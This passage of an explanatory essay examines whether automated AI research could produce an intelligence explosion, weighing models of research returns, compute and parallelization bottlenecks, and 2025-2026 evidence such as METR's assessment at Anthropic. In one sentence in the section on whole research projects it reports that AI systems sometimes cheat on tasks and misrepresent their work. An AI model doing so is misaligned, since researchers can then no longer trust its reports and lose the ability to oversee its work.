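However, all these calculations start from today's pace, and full automation might immediately make progress much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies employ only thousands. Even with λ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast.

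Nobody has tested Jones's equation on a jump like that. Economists have used it for growth of a few per cent a year, and it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

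Davidson and Houlden's model combines an initial jump with diminishing returns and a ceiling. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that a software-driven intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in its specific numbers.

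### More researchers or better ones?

Measuring progress by efficiency assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In this model the share keeps rising but never reaches 100 per cent, so an explosion doesn't require full automation.

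AI research can outrun diminishing returns only if efficiency and capability both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Judging by how long people take to do the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60 per cent of the research work that AI can't yet do. The returns for capability, calculated in a similar way to r, come to 3.45, which is above the threshold of 1. But this figure uses 96 test tasks to represent all AI research, and its range is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22.

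In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, progress accelerated indefinitely in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The figure also includes cases in which the acceleration would take decades to become noticeable. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined.

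### When r is below 1

If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Improvement continues but falls further and further behind exponential growth. Suppose again that A starts at a pace that would triple it in a year. With s = 0.9, the growth rate takes about nine years to halve. After ten years, A is about 1,700 times its starting value, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling every year. With s = 0.5, the growth rate halves in less than two years, and A grows only about 42-fold in ten years.

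When s is close to the threshold, whether it is above or below makes little difference for a long time. In ten years, A would grow about 34,000-fold with s = 0.99 and 113,000-fold with s = 1.01. The second figure is about 3.3 times the first, which is little more than one year's progress at the original pace.

Diminishing returns also don't prevent a short burst of rapid progress. Eth and Davidson imagine that software is doubling every month when AI systems take over the research, with r at 0.7. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. That is similar to their rough estimate of the pace of AI progress in early 2025, which includes gains from better hardware. Progress in later years would be much slower.

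In a more extreme example, the doubling time falls to three days and r is 0.9. The first year brings about 30 doublings, which Eth and Davidson count as five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at that pace, and the third about one year. More than half of the first year's gains come in its first three months, so this would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even though progress slows from the first week.

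## What could stretch the process from months to decades

The calculations so far mostly assume that AI systems can do all of AI research and never have to wait. Real research needs chips for experiments, people for whatever machines can't yet do, data to learn from, and time for each training run to finish. The tightest of these limits roughly sets the pace of progress, and when it is loosened, another may take its place.

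### Chips for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold while the chips available for their experiments stayed the same. They would then have to wait for chips, unless the additional thinking made up for the shortage by helping them choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

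Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, no number of researchers can get past a certain level of output on a fixed stock of chips. The table assumes that researchers and compute start out with equal weight:

| σ | Research output with 1,000 times as many researchers on the same chips |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330 times as much |
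| 1 | About 32 times |
| 0.5 | Just under twice |
| 0 | No change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced staff against compute between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies increased compute per employee more than in proportion to this change, compute was probably a good substitute for staff. On this model σ is 2.58, and an explosion on fixed hardware looks possible.

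Their second model counts experiments instead of calculations. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it divides research compute by the compute used to train those models. Calculations have become cheaper, but the price of a nearly full-size experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if their staff couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

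The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of near-full-size experiments. The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In the second model, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the model's very close fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

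The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any central estimate for AI software in the previous section's table. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

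The obvious way around the shortage is to learn more from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many. But a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large tests from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, though such tests may reveal little about what works in much larger ones. Ho and Whitfill want experiments designed to resolve the dispute, which seems more promising than another attempt to estimate the answer from 27 data points.

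If experiments turn out to be the tightest limit, software progress would still continue at a pace set by the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little under six years. If supply doubled only every two years, the same increase would take twenty years.

### The last tenth of the work

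Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI can do nine weeks' worth of it instantly. The remaining week still takes a week, so the project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's share of the work will make it go any faster. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work m times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. It gives the following results:

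| Work left at human pace | AI 10 times as fast at the rest | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design. If writing candidate designs takes a fifth of a project and AI does it twenty times as fast, the whole project speeds up by less than a quarter. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could fit a century of biology into five to ten years. If 90 per cent of the work is routine and 10 per cent consists of insights that each depend on the one before, the century would take ten years. To fit a year of progress into a month, AI would have to leave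 less than a twelfth of the work at human pace.

The law is too pessimistic in one way, because people don't sit idle while machines do their old jobs. They can move to the work that remains. Tadepalli allows for this in the task-based model behind *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Research in this model consists of a great many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The company assigns its L human researchers, and the compute that runs its AI researchers, wherever they help most. Doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, and the elasticity σ now measures how well. With unlimited AI labour, the most research the company could do is

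L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is ten times what the people could do alone, as under Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 370 times. But even AI researchers equivalent to a thousand times the human staff would bring only about a 210-fold increase.

Cheaper AI labour isn't enough for an explosion, because the tasks AI can't do limit total research. Teaching AI new tasks isn't enough either. Suppose a company can run the equivalent of 99 AI researchers for each person. Total research then can't exceed a hundred times what the people could do alone. It reaches that limit once AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, so learning the rest brings no further benefit.

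Now let a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology make AI labour η per cent more efficient and shrink the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent. With λ for duplicated effort and β for the growing difficulty of ideas, as before, an explosion requires both

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

At Tadepalli's value of σ, the second threshold is only 39 per cent as high as the first, so the remaining human tasks are less of an obstacle than they seem, provided that AI keeps taking them over. Slow improvement in efficiency is more likely to hold the process back. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by how fast efficiency was improving, none in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85 per cent in the fastest fifth did.

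The model leaves out experiments and training runs, so it can't rule out that these would hold back an explosion. It also assumes that every task will eventually be automated. If some tasks never were, the acceleration would eventually stop, but perhaps not soon. With σ at 0.61 and 1 per cent of tasks reserved for people, the ceiling would be more than 100,000 times what the people could do alone.

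Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard. *Does AI speed up research?* compares AI agents to a fruit-picking robot that is cheap to run but can reach only the low apples. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to the best algorithms worth about a week of professional work, and running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. Running more copies doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do, so the length of the delay depends on how quickly agents become able to do harder tasks. If AI halved the share of research that only humans can do every year, that share would take nine years to fall from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or a little over two years if AI halved it every three months.

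### Fields where the answers come slowly

AI systems have learned much of what they know from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, many thousands of times and without waiting for anyone. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on AI's progress from 2023, when a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, to the autumn of 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to go the same way, because a computer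 can check its results too.

Feedback comes more slowly in other fields. Suppose mastering a subject takes twenty rounds of trial and error, each building on the last. If each round takes an hour, all twenty take less than a day. If each is a six-month crop experiment, they take ten years, and if each is a five-year medical trial, they take a century. Researchers can test more ideas by running trials in parallel, but they can't test an idea that depends on the results of a trial that hasn't finished. Accurate simulations would help, but researchers would first have to check them against reality.

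AI research falls in between. A computer can test within minutes whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new neural network design still works at full size takes far more time and compute.

### Better at AI research and little else

Feedback is more plentiful in some domains than in others, which is one reason the narrow capabilities that help AI research in Cunningham and colleagues' model could accelerate on their own. The broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each efficiency gain kept improving them strongly enough, and a lack of data about the world outside the computer could weaken that effect. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce a superintelligence with abilities in every domain.

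Good's threshold requires machines to surpass people at every intellectual activity, so AI could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year and still need decades to reach it. Those decades might not feel slow, especially to mathematicians and security engineers. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and computer hacking long before it became superhuman in general.

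Unevenness within AI research could cause the kind of growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which end when a process that AI can't improve holds back the rest. A spurt can also end when a process has little room left to improve. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already achieve half of its maximum speed, they can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a change takes little computing time, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes a lot, as in designing new kinds of network.

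Progress that comes in spurts could take a long time. If each spurt improved AI tenfold and was followed by a three-year wait for a breakthrough of some other kind, a millionfold improvement would take six spurts and at least fifteen years, even if the spurts took no time.

### Waiting for training runs

If a training run takes three months, twenty in a row take five years. The runs can't happen at the same time if each depends on the results of the one before.

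Besides training an existing model further, Chan and colleagues suggest shortening the wait with more efficient training methods, which reach a given level of capability sooner. Cutting a run from ninety days to three on the same chips leaves a thirtieth of the compute, so training must become thirty times as efficient just to produce an equally good system. Producing a better one in three days would require a further gain in efficiency. Nobody has direct evidence of how much either method can shorten the wait.

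Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, agrees with Ho and Whitfill that adding researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast, and this limit applies to more than training runs. Making a robot factory more productive, for example, would probably take several rounds of changes and tests, however many engineers worked on it.

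Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model. This is whatever allows people or machines to divide up research, work on the parts at the same time and put the results together, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. He distinguishes three cases:

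1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration.

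The standard equation gives a feel for how long the second case might take. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, so that r is 2, and suppose that the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^p. The growth exponent then becomes 0.5 + p for any p up to 1. If A would triple every year at the initial pace, the times are:

| p | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.6 years |
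| 0.75 | 3.3 years |
| 0.55 | 16 years |
| 0.5 or less | Never |

The third row is optimistic, since A would have to grow by a factor of 10^20 and would probably reach a ceiling first. All four rows have the same r, so past data on research effort and efficiency can't distinguish an explosion within two years from no explosion at all unless they also show how well research divides up.

Some evidence suggests that it divides up badly at present. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes AI systems working in parallel to improve a piece of software. One system, the adviser, proposed a different task for each of three workers. When the experimenters withheld these instructions, all three workers wrote code for the same missing feature, and none improved the score. Similar overlap occurred in all three runs without instructions. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction and repetition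 will grow as developers add compute and agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but does little to help them solve harder ones.

The wasted effort in the experiment with the three workers came from hiding instructions that already existed, which suggests that sharing them would help. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, since copies of one system can share code and results without years of training. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how much work can go on in parallel. He adds that AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and that they wouldn't leave to found rival companies. Copies of one model now tend to share biases, which he considers a severe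 limitation, but developers may be able to make them more diverse.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives less weight to harder research in general, and suggests that it may be only a minor friction once hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers are at work. It would be strange if so many had no noticeable effect. But they could speed up research a great deal without its pace continuing to rise, and that continuing rise is what Trammell's third case rules out.

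He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then see, before any intelligence explosion, at what number extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

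Anyone who thinks each of these obstacles can be solved still has to explain why all of them together wouldn't stretch the process to decades. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

His case requires only some loss at each stage of the feedback loop, not a limit that AI can never get past, because the loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its stages. More efficient algorithms have to make AI more capable, more capable AI has to increase research effort, and more effort has to produce better algorithms. If each stage were half as strong as it needed to be, the loop would have an eighth of the necessary strength. Full automation doesn't fix this by itself, because machines face diminishing returns too.

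Naam supports the argument with figures from inside the companies. OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each (a token is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes), but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of token use went with about 7 per cent more experiments. In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of the tasks that AI can do inside companies with estimates based on benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. He also cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. On that view, much of the help from AI has gone into keeping up with problems that are getting harder.

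The figure for experiments is ambiguous. Researchers who share a limited stock of chips can't run many more experiments however much help they have, though they may be running better ones. So the figure may reflect a shortage of compute more than any weakness in AI. Such a shortage would still hinder an explosion on fixed hardware, but much less so if Whitfill and Wu's first model is right and better thinking can replace experiments.

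The estimate of a five-to-tenfold gap is also less secure than the general argument. Naam illustrates it with the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation finds a much smaller gap. They estimate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself, and that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent but has been rising lately. If the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two, a few more improvements might be enough, but a tenfold shortfall would probably require a different kind of AI.

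Naam's claim in September that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration was soon challenged. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that this understates the help from AI. AI doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data, so on this argument research work must have far more than doubled for overall progress to double. That may well be true, but it supports Naam as much as it refutes him, because it implies that even a very large increase in research work only doubles progress.

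Patel's analogy with mathematics is a better reply. Recent averages are a poor guide if AI improves at research as suddenly as it did at proving theorems, and Naam agrees that breakthroughs could change the trend. How good the analogy is depends on how much of AI research a computer can check quickly. Even Patel, who says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030, has long argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

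Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" and doubts only that AI will suddenly turn into incomprehensible superintelligence any time soon. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. That transition would take about fourteen years, which is far slower than Naam's opponents expect but only about as long as Stapledon's first Great Brain would have needed for its elementary education.

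## How strong the feedback was in 2025 and 2026

People who argue about whether AI is already speeding up its own development often cite measurements of different things. A company can have AI write nearly all its code and still develop new models no faster, if coding wasn't the bottleneck. Its AI systems can finish whole projects alone without changing the pace much, if the projects are minor. And research can run at twice its old speed for years without speeding up any further, which would be a huge gain but not an intelligence explosion.

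There are therefore four separate questions: how much companies use AI in their research, how much of the work AI does alone, how much faster the research goes, and whether the acceleration could sustain itself. Evidence about use is easy to find, but there is much less about self-sustaining acceleration, which matters most for an explosion.

### How much companies use AI

The leading companies now use AI in almost all their research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its programming, technical design and search for research ideas.

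Spending has grown quickly too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites a September report from OpenAI on the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their spending on coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July announcement that the share of its research compute going to such agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth was from a small base, because the share can't have started above 1 per cent.

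Neither the amount of code written nor the amount spent measures how much research gets done. When code takes little effort to produce, people write more of it, including code they would once have thought not worth the trouble. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's spending figure covers only the heaviest users, and some of the money may pay for many agents trying the same thing. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's token use with its number of experiments is another reason not to infer much from use alone.

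### How much AI does alone

Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the resulting speedup. If people no longer spent any time on 26 per cent of the work and did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A doubling would therefore need gains from elsewhere, such as AI's help with the work that people still direct. Even 1.35 may be too high, because agents probably do some jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, and these raise AI's share without saving anyone time.

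*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that the company's model, Claude, would lead its research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) Five months of data are a weak basis for this projection, especially if companies hand over the easiest work first.

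Companies' own tests show fast improvement on coding tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to speed up the same kind of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

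Research also requires choosing what to try. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time.

If that carries over to everyday research, better decisions would waste fewer of the scarce chips that experiments need. But a win rate measures only how often Claude's choice was better, not by how much, so it isn't enough to work out how many experiments the better choices would save.

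The evidence on whether AI can carry out whole research projects is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning venue. They also report that AI systems working alone have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly relative to human ones. But they also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses both in judging what to try and in carrying it out.

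These findings are compatible because a system can usually choose a good next step and still go wrong over a whole project, where one bad decision may spoil everything that follows. A workshop paper also has to meet a lower standard than an improvement that a leading company would use. Four attempts are too few to show how often agents fail.

AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note. This is particularly bad for the feedback loop because researchers who can't trust what a system reports have to check it themselves, at human pace.

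### Asking people how much faster they work

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, and the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The median estimate for speed was 3 times. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher, because doing a task faster doesn't make the task more valuable. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

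Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure, roughly 4 times, when the company surveyed them about Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped as much as letting every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. The author considered this very unlikely.

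METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their productivity. Self-reports may even get the direction of that effect wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study in which AI made software engineers less productive.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, then applied several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about code quality is weak, given Anthropic's own caveat. Still, the calculation shows that the gain could be small only if the code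 had become considerably worse or wordier.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The details here follow Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and use of AI. METR accepted free tokens for the work but no payment.

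METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the older scores are too low, the 1.9 figure overstates the acceleration.

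Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the most recent of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, the growth of the index is a ratio between two average rates, so it shows that progress was faster in the last year than before, but not whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year.

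METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other things probably contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for growth in research compute reduces AI's share to less than half. He reasons that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since otherwise they have to wait to test their ideas.

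Tadepalli uses an equation in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubled research labour and the company also doubled research compute, software progress would be twice as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only about 46 per cent faster. In a software-driven intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so the part of the acceleration that came from buying more chips couldn't continue. This is true even though AI could reasonably be credited with the whole acceleration if the company bought the chips to keep its faster researchers busy.

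Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Readers of the public version therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

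The verdict does at least differ from what Anthropic had told the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public August report described a substantial gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. Using the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR judges in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

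### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress has. Her calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software alone caused the doubling, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times.
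2. Better software comes from research labour and from compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour has grown, labour must have grown by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10 times.

She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports have been unreliable, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Tadepalli's argument also undermines the second step, because if compute for experiments grew faster too, labour could have grown much less.

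The estimates look contradictory until one notices that they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Technical workers' own estimates of the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview | Employees' own estimates of their productivity | About 4 |
| Kwa | Researchers' output, inferred from lines of code | More than 2 |
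| Cotra | Research labour, inferred from overall progress | About 10 |
| METR's assessment | Overall progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

A company could truthfully report a tenfold gain in labour and a twofold gain in progress in the same month. Only the gain in progress bears directly on how soon more capable systems arrive.

### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Suppose that AI really has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Whether the pace would keep rising without more staff or chips depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities, which has to be greater than 1:

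(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first quantity is r, the returns to research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute or algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, so one point corresponds to about 17 per cent more compute.

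The remaining factor, the amount of research effort that one more point adds, must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to be greater than 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a longer period. They started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point raised it by about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

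They chose the fourfold figure, which they thought very likely too high, so that the estimate would favour acceleration. The estimate is also generous because it treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in research effort, though research needs experiments too. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour doubles the effort, and each point brings a little over 4 per cent. On the same assumption, even Cotra's tenfold gain, spread over the same 16 points, would bring between 7 and 8 per cent per point.

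But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the benefit has been growing. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the second doubling in the fourfold gain had come in the last four points, each of those points would have brought a gain of about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary so much. Cunningham and colleagues list several. Keeping their other assumptions, these give:

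| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, even the old average of 9 per cent would be enough. But the threshold may be higher, because OpenAI's hundredfold shift of research compute towards coding agents suggests that research effort has lately grown more than threefold a year. Unless efficiency has sped up as well, r would then be lower.

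The calibration supports a fairly weak conclusion, that the loop had probably not become self-sustaining by mid-2026 but may not have been far off. Chan and colleagues write that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they rely on the same calibration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR later judged that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

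A company could get better evidence by measuring how much each new model adds to its research. For example, it might assign successive models to research teams at random and compare what the teams achieve. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, which would allow a better estimate of r.

### What AI researchers expected

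Researchers disagreed about an explosion before most of these measurements existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI gets better at programming, then takes on parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers at the leading companies found explosive growth more plausible than academics did.

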